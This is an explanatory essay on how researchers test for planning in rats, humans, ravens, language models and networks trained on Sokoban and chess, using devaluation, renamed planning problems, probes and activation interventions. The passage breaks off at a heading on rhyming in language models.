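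An animal that presses a lever because of the food it expects should prefer the other lever once that food has been linked to illness. A habit reflects how well each press was rewarded in the past, and the illness did not follow any press, so an animal acting from habit should press both levers equally.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported an early result of this kind in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever less after illness had made them averse to the food it used to deliver. According to Akam and colleagues, later research established that learned actions are sensitive to devaluation of the reward at first but can lose that sensitivity after long training. This change resembles the one in the plus maze.

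An animal could pass this test without working anything out at the moment of choice. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* examines one way of doing so, called the successor representation. For each action, the system stores a running estimate of which states tend to follow it. The value of the action is then

value = Σ (how much each state tends to follow the action) × (what that state is worth now)

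When illness makes a flavour worth less, the value of the lever that delivers it falls immediately, without the system simulating any presses.

A change further along the route would show whether a rat works forward one stage at a time. Suppose a lever opens a door to a corridor that leads to food. The experimenter puts the rat directly into the corridor, where it finds that the far end is now blocked. If the rat works forward through the stages, it will stop pressing the lever. A rat that has stored "this lever leads to food" will keep pressing until it learns that pressing no longer gets it food.

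Similar doubts apply to a human experiment described in the review *Goals and Habits in the Brain*. Gläscher and colleagues first taught their subjects which states their choices led to, and then told them what those states were worth. According to the review, sensible first choices could only have come from a model of the task, because no choice had yet earned anything. But stored forecasts would also have been enough to produce them. Devaluation is good evidence that a representation of the outcome affects the action, which satisfies the weaker versions of the step criterion. It is much weaker evidence that the animal compares options or looks ahead.

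### An awkward grip

A waiter about to fill an upside-down glass often picks it up with his thumb down, so that his thumb points up once he has turned the glass over. Psychologists call this the end-state comfort effect. David Rosenbaum and colleagues studied it in 1990 by asking people to pick up a horizontal bar with the right hand and stand it on one end.

In an ordinary overhand grip, the right thumb points left. With this grip, standing the bar on its right end leaves the thumb on top, while standing it on its left end leaves the hand twisted, with the thumb underneath. People used the overhand grip when the bar had to stand on its right end and a less natural underhand grip when it had to stand on its left. Someone who picked up bars overhand out of habit would have used the same grip both times.

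The first movement involves a small sacrifice that only the ending makes up for, like the coins that the walker on the grid gives up on the way to its prize. The same objection applies, because adults have handled objects for decades and may have learned to use an underhand grip for "left end down" because it has usually worked out well. A more demanding test would use an unfamiliar object for which the usual grip leads to an uncomfortable finish, and would count only the first attempt.

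### The two-step task

In a devaluation experiment, the experimenter can change the goal only once or twice. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which the value of each option keeps changing. Seventeen people completed about 200 trials each. On every trial they first chose between two options, A and B. Option A usually led to one second stage, a, and option B to another, b, but on 30 per cent of trials the destinations were swapped. At the second stage they chose again and either won money or did not. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so participants had to keep learning.

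The informative trials are those with an unusual transition. Suppose a subject chooses A, lands unexpectedly in b, and wins a reward. Simple reinforcement strengthens whatever came before the reward, so a subject who relies on it should choose A again. A subject who uses a model of the task should reason that b is a good place to be and that B usually leads there, and so switch to B. The table gives the choice that each strategy favours after a subject has chosen A, and its last column is explained below.

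| What happened after choosing A | Reinforcement | Planning | "Reward-as-cue" habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual stage (a), reward | A | A | A |
| Unusual stage (b), reward | A | B | B |
| Usual stage (a), no reward | B | B | B |
| Unusual stage (b), no reward | B | A | A |

Reward made subjects more likely to repeat their first choice, as reinforcement predicts, but this effect also depended on whether the transition had been usual or unusual, as planning predicts. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 61 per cent on reinforcement and 39 per cent on planning.

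Akam and colleagues then simulated agents that produce the planning pattern without evaluating what either option would lead to. They used a simplified version of the task that suits animals, with more reliable transitions and bigger differences between good and bad stages. One agent uses the last outcome as a signal. It chooses A after winning in a or failing to win in b, and B after winning in b or failing to win in a. Simple reinforcement can teach these four fixed responses. As the last column shows, they match the planner's choices in every row.

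Longer runs of trials distinguish that agent from a planner, because only the last trial affects the agent's choice, while a planner also uses earlier ones. A second agent uses all its experience to estimate which stage is currently better, and has a fixed response for each answer. Its behaviour looked much like the planner's in every comparison of choices across trials, and it won about as often. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting complete models of both to the simulated choices. An experimenter who had not thought of the second agent would have had no model of it to fit, and would probably have reported planning.

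In the simplified task, even plain reinforcement can appear to depend on the transition. An agent that already strongly prefers the better option chooses it more often, so it more often experiences a usual transition followed by a reward. It then repeats the choice because of the preference it had before the trial. Akam and colleagues confirmed that an adjustment proposed by other researchers removes this false effect, but it does not help with the two more sophisticated habits.

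They did not conclude that the people in the original experiments were acting from habit. They write that there is strong evidence that people who hear in advance how the task works do use a model of it. They worried mainly about animals, whose long training gives them plenty of time to discover such shortcuts. Planning also brings so little benefit in the original task that an animal has hardly any reason to do it. The simulated planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and the simple reinforcement learner on 55.8 per cent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports the same lack of benefit from its own simulations. A rat that showed no sign of planning in this task might still be able to plan in one where planning earned more reward.

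A later version of the task, in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, occasionally reverses the transitions, so that A starts leading mostly to b. A reward in b then no longer always favors the same next choice, and both habits fail. An agent could still track which stage is better and which way the transitions currently run, and store a response for each combination. But that agent would already know what each option leads to, and would lack only the step of working out its choice from that knowledge.

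### Ravens with tools and tokens

In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) tested five hand-raised ravens on two tasks that wild ravens are not known to perform. The birds learned to open a box with a stone, or to exchange a bottle cap for food with a person. Later, in a different place, they could take one item from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the person appeared only after a delay.

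With a 15-minute delay, the ravens took the bottle cap in 143 of 144 choices and later exchanged about 78 per cent of the caps. They took and used the stone successfully in about 79 per cent of trials. With a 17-hour delay, the success rates were 89 per cent for the stone and 96 per cent for the cap. When the tray also held a small piece of food, the ravens chose the stone or the cap over the food in about 73 per cent of trials, and in 100 per cent when they could use the object immediately.

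Kabadayi and Osvath gave two arguments that the birds were not choosing out of habit. First, every bird chose the useful object the first time it faced each task, before it could have learned anything from the test itself. Second, if the birds had simply come to value the stone or the cap for its own sake, the delay should not have affected how often they chose it.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the experiment with a learner that never represents the future exchange. It updates two kinds of memory after each experience:

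change in v = α · (u′ + w′ − v)

change in w = α · (u′ + w′ − w)

Here v is the strength of a response to something the animal perceives, such as taking a bottle cap, and w is the value that thing has acquired through experience. The inborn value of whatever comes next is u′, its acquired value is w′, and α is the learning rate. Value spreads backwards through w. Food gives value to the sight of the person who buys caps, and that sight then strengthens the response of taking a cap.

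In Lind's simulations, the good food was worth 6, the small piece of food 2, and the learning rate was 0.2. Starting from zero, the sight of the buyer would acquire a value (w) of 1.2 after one exchange, about 4.0 after five, and almost exactly 6 after 35, the number of training exchanges the ravens had. A learner with that history will leave the small piece of food and take the cap. Without w, the simulated ravens increasingly took the small piece of food instead.

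This undermines the argument from first trials, because the training before the test had already made the useful objects attractive. The simulation also performed better without a delay, because each correct choice then led straight to food. It reproduced the difference between the ravens and the apes in a comparable experiment by Mulcahy and Call. The apes did worse, and they had received less training and no chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless.

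The simulation fits other results less well. It underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone. It also implied that they would almost never choose the small piece of food over a bottle cap, but they did so in about 27 per cent of trials with the 15-minute delay. Lind acknowledges that performance dropped more in the birds than in the simulation. A planner that cares less about distant rewards would show such a drop, but so would an associative learner with different settings, so the mismatch doesn't favour either explanation.

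Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, also argued that the raven study does not demonstrate planning. Osvath and Kabadayi had already answered earlier critics in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*. As Lind quotes it, their reply defines flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what one can currently perceive, in areas where one has no inborn predisposition. Lind points out that the simulated ravens satisfy this definition, although they cannot imagine a future event. So the two sides disagree partly about the birds and partly about what "planning" means. Lind's learner plans by a definition based on behaviour but not by the step criterion, because it responds to a value that the cap has already acquired.

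Devaluation could help to show whether the ravens are planning. Between training and test, the experimenter would put them off the food that the person gives for caps. The associative learner's v and w are numbers that don't record which food produced them, so it would keep choosing the cap until it had experienced a disappointing result, whereas a planner would lose interest in the cap at once. Lind recommends testing without rewards, as in devaluation studies, because the ravens kept earning food throughout the original tests. *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of bird cognition, lists planning in ravens among the questions still in dispute, although it argues that birds have abilities beyond association. It mentions inexperienced chicks that go round a barrier by first moving away from what they want, as James's frog did.

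### Blocks under other names

Language models can write out a plan, and a program can check whether it works. The usual example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. *ARBOR* (2026) reprints the rules as they appear in prompts. They allow four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, or unstack it. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can't take a block that has another on top of it.

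Suppose an orange block is on a blue one and the goal is to have blue on orange. One solution is to unstack orange, put it down, pick up blue and stack it on orange. A program called VAL checks such plans by simulating them. As *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) explains, VAL tests whether each action is permitted when its turn comes and whether the goal holds at the end. A plan that starts by picking up blue fails immediately because orange is on top of blue. A plan that unstacks orange, puts it down and stops is executable, because each action is permitted, but not valid, because it doesn't reach the goal.

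PlanBench, for several years the most widely used test of this kind, states formal planning problems in ordinary English. Another version changes the names. *AlgoPilot* (2026) gives "attack", "succumb" and "overcome" as examples of the new action names. The rules are the same, so translating the names turns any plan for the original problem into a plan for the renamed one. A conventional planning program doesn't use the meanings of names, so it does equally well on both. A language model that had memorised solutions, or relied on what it had read about stacking things, should do much worse on the renamed version.

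Early language models did badly on the ordinary version and almost completely failed the renamed one, and many researchers concluded that they could not plan. Newer models have overturned that result. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new problems from eight domains, and they have since extended the work to models from 2026. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The models were not allowed to use tools, and VAL checked every plan. For a second set of results, the researchers replaced all names with random strings.

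| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. It ran on a single processor with a limit of 30 minutes per problem, while the language models used far more computing power. The models also wrote out long reasoning before answering, so the results concern planning with written reasoning, not what a network can do in a single forward pass.

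All the language models that solved any problems did worse with random names. This does not necessarily mean that they were matching familiar words instead of planning, because a person who had to remember that "qxv" means "pick up" would also make more slips while thinking in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote considerably more reasoning for the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

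A high score on renamed problems is not conclusive either, because a model may recognise the original domain despite the new names. According to Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning often identified Sokoban from the structure of the rules alone. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never the other four. Recognition does not seem to have helped it much, though, since by their figures random names lowered its total by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. This comparison relies on the model's visible reasoning, and *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) notes that Google's public interface provides only a summary of the reasoning. The model might have recognised a domain without the summary mentioning it.

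Different methods can produce a valid plan, and some need little look-ahead. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up, which always works. The model has to represent the goal and keep accurate track of the blocks over hundreds of steps, but it never has to compare alternatives or foresee a trap. In Sokoban, one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 Sokoban levels with normal names, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini solved all 45 problems in Spanner, a domain where the same few actions repeat. The overall score combines problems that need very different amounts of look-ahead.

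*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024) points out that judging plans only by their validity also hides partial progress. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps correctly. Huang and colleagues trained a language model on solved problems and found that it did poorly on problems unlike those examples. Having it write intermediate reasoning made its plans executable more often but not valid more often, so a test of validity alone would have missed the improvement.

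### Models that go in circles

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. No rule for solving it is as simple as clearing all the blocks onto the table. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave 50 of these puzzles to four models, none of which could run code.

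GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30 per cent of the puzzles when the prompt included worked examples of a search procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with a plain prompt and none with the other prompts, GPT-5-mini never got above 8 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B solved nothing. Invalid moves were a common cause of failure. GPT-5-Thinking reached 68 per cent when it could retry up to three times from the point where it had gone wrong and was given an explanation of the mistake and the length of the shortest solution. Its successful solutions averaged 49 moves, compared with an optimum of 21, and took about 24 minutes each.

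Schepanowski and Ling then tried to separate planning from keeping track of the board. They gave the models the current board and a list of valid moves, asked for one move, made it for them, and repeated this up to 50 times. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time, which ended the attempt, and GPT-5-mini mostly wandered until it ran out of moves. Schepanowski and Ling took this as evidence that the models were weak at planning even when they didn't have to keep track of the board.

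But GPT-5-Thinking had solved 15 of the same puzzles without this help, so the new procedure must have taken away something it needed. Each prompt contained the board, the valid moves and the previous move, but not the plan behind that move. A model might find one long solution, make its first move, and then find a different solution that begins by undoing that move. A person who had to forget their plan after every move might also go in circles. The experiment therefore shows that the models cannot reliably choose good moves one at a time, but it is less informative about whether they can form a plan and follow it.

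The result is also hard to reconcile with GPT-5's success on hundreds of much longer problems in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. The prompts, settings and puzzles were all different. An 8-puzzle can be solved in at most 31 moves, but a player has to search for them, whereas a Blocksworld plan can be hundreds of steps long and follow from one rule. A model that can solve long Blocksworld problems but not 8-puzzles may be good at carrying out a method and poor at search.

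### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute over failures of this kind began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could increase, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Close to that size, the models wrote less reasoning instead of more, and giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Many readers concluded from the paper that the models only appeared to reason.

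Alex Lawsen, who credited Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author, replied that the test was at fault. A tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767. The models had at most 64,000 tokens, fewer than two per move, so they could not have written out the full answer. Models did well when Lawsen asked them for a program that would print the moves. He also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river by boat, had no solution. The Apple researchers had counted every answer to these as a failure.

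The criticism of the river puzzle is decisive for the impossible versions, since no planner could have solved them. The length limit explains failures with 15 discs but not with 10, because a 10-disc puzzle takes 1,023 moves, which leaves more than 60 tokens per move. In the Apple experiments, one model's first mistake with 10 discs often came at around the hundredth move, long before it could have run out of tokens. Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated parts of the study without the impossible river puzzles. The models they tested solved large river puzzles but still had trouble at about eight discs, even when they only had to give a few moves at a time.

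A sudden collapse can also come from small errors that add up. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and never repairs a mistake. It will complete 5 discs in about 97 per cent of attempts, 10 discs in 36 per cent and 12 discs in fewer than 2 per cent. A graph of its success rate against the number of discs would look as if the model had suddenly stopped being able to reason, even though it chose moves in the same way throughout.

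The Tower of Hanoi is an odd test of planning, because a player can solve it without looking ahead. One method is to alternate between moving the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that does not involve that disc. A model that fails after a hundred correct moves has made a mistake in following a routine, and one that finishes may only have followed the routine. The failure still counts under the outcome criterion, because the model does not reliably reach the goal, but neither result is strong evidence for or against planning under the step criterion.

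A wrong move may not show what a model has represented. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examined language models trained on correct plans for problems like Blocksworld. In some cases, the models' internal activations distinguished permitted actions from forbidden ones, but their output probabilities did not. A checker like VAL tests only the plan, so it would reject one containing a forbidden action regardless of the model's activations.

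## Networks trained on Sokoban and chess

Researchers have tested one kind of network for planning by examining both its performance and its internal workings. Guez and colleagues trained a general-purpose network on Sokoban and several other games and judged it by how well it played. Others then trained networks of the same design on Sokoban and worked out much of how they choose their moves.

### Why Sokoban punishes early mistakes

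The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight area surrounded by a wall. Because the player can push boxes but not pull them, many mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved again. A box against the outer wall can slide along it but never leave it, so it can't reach a target unless one lies along that wall. A box can also block a corridor that the player needs to get behind another box. The push that blocks the corridor may bring the box closer to a target, and the damage may not show until dozens of moves later.

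A player who always makes the push that looks best at the moment will therefore get stuck on many levels. Bush and colleagues also note that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and nobody has found a method for solving any problem of this kind, Sokoban included, that stays fast as the levels grow.

### Judging the network by its play

The network keeps a grid of activations laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. At each update, the same rule computes every square's new numbers from its previous numbers, those of its neighbours, and a summary of the whole board. The version that did best overall has three such layers and runs through them three times before each move. It carries its activations over from one move to the next, so it can continue earlier computation.

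Guez and colleagues trained the network only with rewards: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, minus 1 for pushing a box off a target, and a tiny penalty for every step. They didn't give it the rules of Sokoban or a search procedure. This is called model-free reinforcement learning because the network isn't given a model of the game.

Their first criterion was generalisation. They trained the network on 900,000 levels and tested it on new ones. Several of the networks they compared it with had some built-in planning components.

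| Network | Built-in planning machinery | New levels solved after a billion training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues' network | none | 99% |
| Deep residual network | none | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | none | 92% |
| Imagination-augmented agent | simulates future moves | 84% |
| Same design without the grid | none | 74% |
| Tree-structured network | mirrors a search tree | 57% |
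| Value iteration network | mirrors dynamic programming | 56% |

The machinery was evidently not necessary for success. Storing the network's memory as a grid was more important, since a version that stored it as a flat list failed on about a quarter of the levels. Some of the network's ability to generalise may therefore come from a layout that suits the game. The network also worked on levels with more boxes than it was trained on. With seven boxes instead of four, its performance dropped by 3.5 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent for a smaller version with one layer that ran only once per move.

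The second criterion, data efficiency, rests on the idea that the rules of a game are easier to learn than the right answer for every position, so a planner should need fewer examples. When Guez and colleagues used only 10,000 training levels, the larger network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, and the smaller one did 33.5 points worse. With 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on their training levels, probably because so small a set contained too few easy levels to start from. These comparisons show that the larger network learned something more general than the smaller one, but they do not compare a known planner with a known non-planner.

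To test the third criterion, thinking time, Guez and colleagues gave the network up to ten extra steps at the start of a level, during which its moves had no effect. It then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, while the flat version did not improve. The network must have done something useful in those steps, but not necessarily compared routes. Most information in this design travels from square to square, so the extra steps might only have given information time to spread across the whole board.

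### Reading the plan from the grid

Bush and colleagues looked for evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them, which are their three conditions for planning. To look for plans, they had to guess what form a plan would take. They reasoned that a network that works square by square would probably also plan square by square, so they probed for two pieces of information about each square. One is the direction from which the agent will step onto the square later in the level, if it does. The other is the direction in which the agent will push a box off the square, if it does. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

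Bush and colleagues used probes with only 160 adjustable weights. Each probe read 32 numbers, the activations for a single square in one layer. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board itself, and adding the neighbouring squares' activations hardly helped. So the network had already computed what would happen at each square and stored the result there. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for the whole board as arrows, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets, often early in a level, though some had gaps or errors.

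Reading the activations after each internal pass showed several routes forming at a time, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. Bush and colleagues also repeated the waiting experiment, this time with five extra steps, or 15 internal passes. The stored arrows matched the agent's eventual moves more and more closely during those passes, which supports the view that the agent uses the extra time to develop its plan.

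The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from individual examples. In one handmade level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the following passes, the arrows changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the network swapped the targets it had assigned to two boxes, or found a new route after a wall appeared. These revisions would be expected if the network evaluates its plans, but Bush and colleagues present this part of their work as qualitative, and the revisions alone do not show what caused them.

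They tested the third condition by intervening on the network's activations in levels designed with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a longer one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the direction for the first move of the longer route to the activations at the square where that route begins. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route, which would rarely happen if the intervention had merely disrupted the network.

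When Bush and colleagues changed the third layer, the agent walked the longer way in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed a box the longer way in 80.6 per cent. For the first layer, the figures were 94.6 and 56.2 per cent. Random changes of similar size in the third layer succeeded in about 28 and 4 per cent of cases, though the 28 per cent figure varied greatly from one random change to another. They had to renew the "never" signal at every step, so these results show that the network keeps using the stored plan, but not that a single change would last.

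They also examined the network every million steps early in training. It began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once they could decode its plans well with the probes. Both might have improved for some other reason, but the timing fits the idea that extra time helps by improving the plans.

### How the network builds a route

At about the same time, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own network of the same design and tested it on hard levels that nobody had made by hand. Their probe for box movements was over 90 per cent accurate up to 50 moves ahead. When they changed the activations to send a box in a particular direction, the box went that way about half the time. The success rate was 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without stranding the box. The network tended not to carry out changes that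 would have left a box stuck against a wall. If they stopped intervening, the network usually found and followed a better plan.

They also found that the network often walks in circles at the start of a level before making a push that it cannot undo, which gives it more time to plan. During these circles, its plan changes 60 per cent faster than at other times. In levels where misplacing the first box can make the rest impossible, the network tended to place that box about four steps too early, and forcing it to wait for six steps prevented the mistake. The gain that Guez and colleagues had measured from the network's behaviour thus seems to come largely from finishing the plan before pushing.

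Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later described the plan without probes in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They examined all 96 of the network's channels, each of which has one number for each square of the board, and found that 59 stored routes. One channel, for example, is active on the squares from which a box will move right. Some channels hold moves for the near future and others hold later ones, so the network can store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times. Stopping the 59 route channels from carrying information from one step to the next reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

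Because each channel has a meaning, the researchers could read part of the planning method from the weights that connect the channels. Suppose a box stands several squares to the left of a target, with open floor between them. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The network recognises the box and the target and marks the squares next to them with "right".
2. At each update, one set of weights extends the marks forward from the box by a square, and another extends them backward from the target. The two ends meet.
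3. If there is a wall in the way, the network puts a negative value there. The same weights carry this value back along the route and erase its last few squares.
4. Weaker connections allow the route to turn, so a new branch can grow where the old one has failed.
5. Where two routes conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

The network learned from rewards that a box pushed right moves one square to the right, and the weights in the second step contain this part of the rules of Sokoban. The researchers tested the account by predicting that stronger extension weights would help the network sustain longer routes. When they multiplied these weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They also found route channels and extension weights in four other networks that they trained separately.

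A network that plays like a planner might run something like a search or rely on many learned rules of thumb, and this network does some of each. Every extension weight is a simple local rule, but the rule applies to places where a box will be as well as places where boxes are now. Before the agent moves, the network applies such rules repeatedly to compute later states. This is look-ahead, even though no single part of the network does anything resembling deliberation.

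Probes, interventions and the weights themselves have therefore established that the network represents plans and uses them. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, and depends on what "evaluate" means. If it means discovering that a route runs into a wall and abandoning it, the weights show how the network does this. There is little evidence that the network evaluates plans in the stronger sense of predicting how good the results of several plans would be and choosing the best. Routes compete in the fifth step, but a stronger activation need not mean a better outcome. In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan and did not find one. They also found that extra thinking time did not help most on the levels where a standard search program has to examine the most positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search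 in this sense.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Without the search, the network can propose a move in a single forward pass, and it plays well enough this way to beat most amateurs. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether the network looks ahead within that pass. The 15-layer network treats each square of the board much as a language model treats a token, so the researchers could examine what it stored about each square.

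The test of Leela, a chess network, required positions in which a good move is hard to find without looking ahead. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the player's moves in that line a probability above 10 per cent. Of the rest, they kept only those in which Leela gave each of these moves at least 50 per cent and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

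In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting both sides' moves. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, information about h4 should affect that choice.

To test this, the researchers made a second version of each position by adding, removing or moving one piece. They chose changes that made the winning move a bad one but barely affected the smaller network's output. Then they ran Leela on the original position while replacing its activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered version. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Replacing those for the most influential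 other square in each position, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move ends, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

A further experiment makes it less likely that h4 matters only because it is useful in the present position. Leela contains groups of attention heads, components that pass information between squares, that match how particular pieces move. Some connect a square to those a rook could reach from it, and others do this for bishops or knights. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from passing information out of the square where the rook would land. In 60 per cent of the puzzles tested this way, the log odds of the best first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The rook has not yet reached that square, so the network seems to be working out what the rook would do once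 it arrived.

Another head carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Cutting that one connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a bigger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe given the first move identified the square where the third move would end with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same probe on an untrained network.

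### How far the look-ahead reaches

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move is the player's fourth, three turns after the one the network is choosing. Probes could still recover some information about it, but with low accuracy, and it appears to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The effect of the fifth move on the choice of the first varied greatly with the type of position.

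Cruz found signs of the same pattern at the third, fifth and seventh moves. A later move mattered most when the opponent had just captured on the square the player had moved to and the player's next move went somewhere else. It mattered least when the player's next move captured on the square the opponent had just moved to. The network therefore seems to reuse a general mechanism, although some of its components matter much more when a checkmate is near.

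Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line of play at a time and did not claim that Leela compares lines. Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network gave a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. This shows that the network looks along both lines, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares them. The probabilities of all the legal moves add up to one, so anything that makes one of two favoured moves less likely will tend to make the other more likely, even if the network scores each line separately. Still, scoring each first move by where it leads and then favouring the higher score would be a simple form of comparison. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments could not distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

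### Solutions that the network finds and discards

Leela can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found the move the network would have chosen after each layer by skipping the later ones. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first after a middle or late layer but not in the final output. They applied the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, except that they selected puzzles with this kind of failure, and found 8,648, compared with 23,601 in the corresponding set of solved puzzles. Nearly half of the failures involved a line that ended in checkmate.

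The look-ahead still worked in the puzzles that the network failed. The square of the third move had the same unusual influence, though the effects were somewhat smaller, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. But the network chose a different kind of move. Most of the winning lines involved giving up a piece, while in about two-thirds of the failures the network played a quiet move. When the researchers altered its activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had failed.

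The last layer greatly improves the network's play in whole games, and a preference for safe moves usually helps. But training would not have required the override in these positions. Leela's network learns to match the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the failed puzzles, it put an average of 93.1 per cent of its effort into the correct move.

This matters for the step criterion because look-ahead can affect a network's output without deciding its move. The network used its look-ahead, which made the winning move more probable than it would otherwise have been, but the move it actually played came from a different preference. The network planned if the criterion requires only that a represented future affect the output, but not if that future must explain why the network played this particular move.

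### How often the network looks ahead

Jenner and colleagues looked for look-ahead in positions they chose as likely to require it. They kept 2.5 per cent of the original puzzles, and puzzles are already more tactical than most positions in a game. Their results therefore do not show how often Leela looks ahead, and the researchers do not claim that it does so in every position. Human players also judge many positions without calculating.

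This objection limits the finding but does not undermine it. The researchers chose their filters by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on results from inside the network, and a puzzle could pass the filters whether or not look-ahead was present. Choosing hard puzzles would not by itself explain why the rook heads matter for rook moves but not for bishop moves. Sandmann and colleagues also remove one possible source of bias by showing similar effects in puzzles that Leela gets wrong. The other remains, because those puzzles also had to be hard for the smaller network.

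In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. This happens in only 47 per cent of the original puzzles. Most of the effects are much weaker in the other 17 per cent of the selected puzzles. Leela may look ahead less in those positions, or it may do so with components that nobody has identified yet.

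Measuring how often Leela looks ahead would require repeating the experiments on positions drawn at random from ordinary games. Many of these have several reasonable moves and no single best line, so it would be unclear which future squares to test. If replacing the activations for a square had no effect, the network might have judged the position without looking ahead, or it might have looked along a different line. Until someone solves this problem, the evidence supports the claim that Leela looks ahead in many difficult tactical positions, but not that it chooses its moves this way in general.

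The objection has less force for Sokoban. Bush and colleagues used handmade levels for their interventions, but Taufeeque and colleagues tested the route channels on 10,000 moves from standard levels of medium difficulty. They changed the channels for box and agent movements to make the agent take a different action, and this worked 88.1 per cent of the time. That network seems to use a stored plan regularly when choosing a move.

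## Rhyming and other forward-looking word choices in language models

In chess and Sokoban, researchers can work out from the rules which future squares to examine. Ordinary text rarely has such a definite target, but a rhyming couplet comes close. The last word of the first line limits how the second line can end but leaves the rest of that line open. A model that improvises can rhyme as well as one that plans, so evidence of planning has to come from the words before the rhyme and the activations that produce them.

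### The carrot and the rabbit

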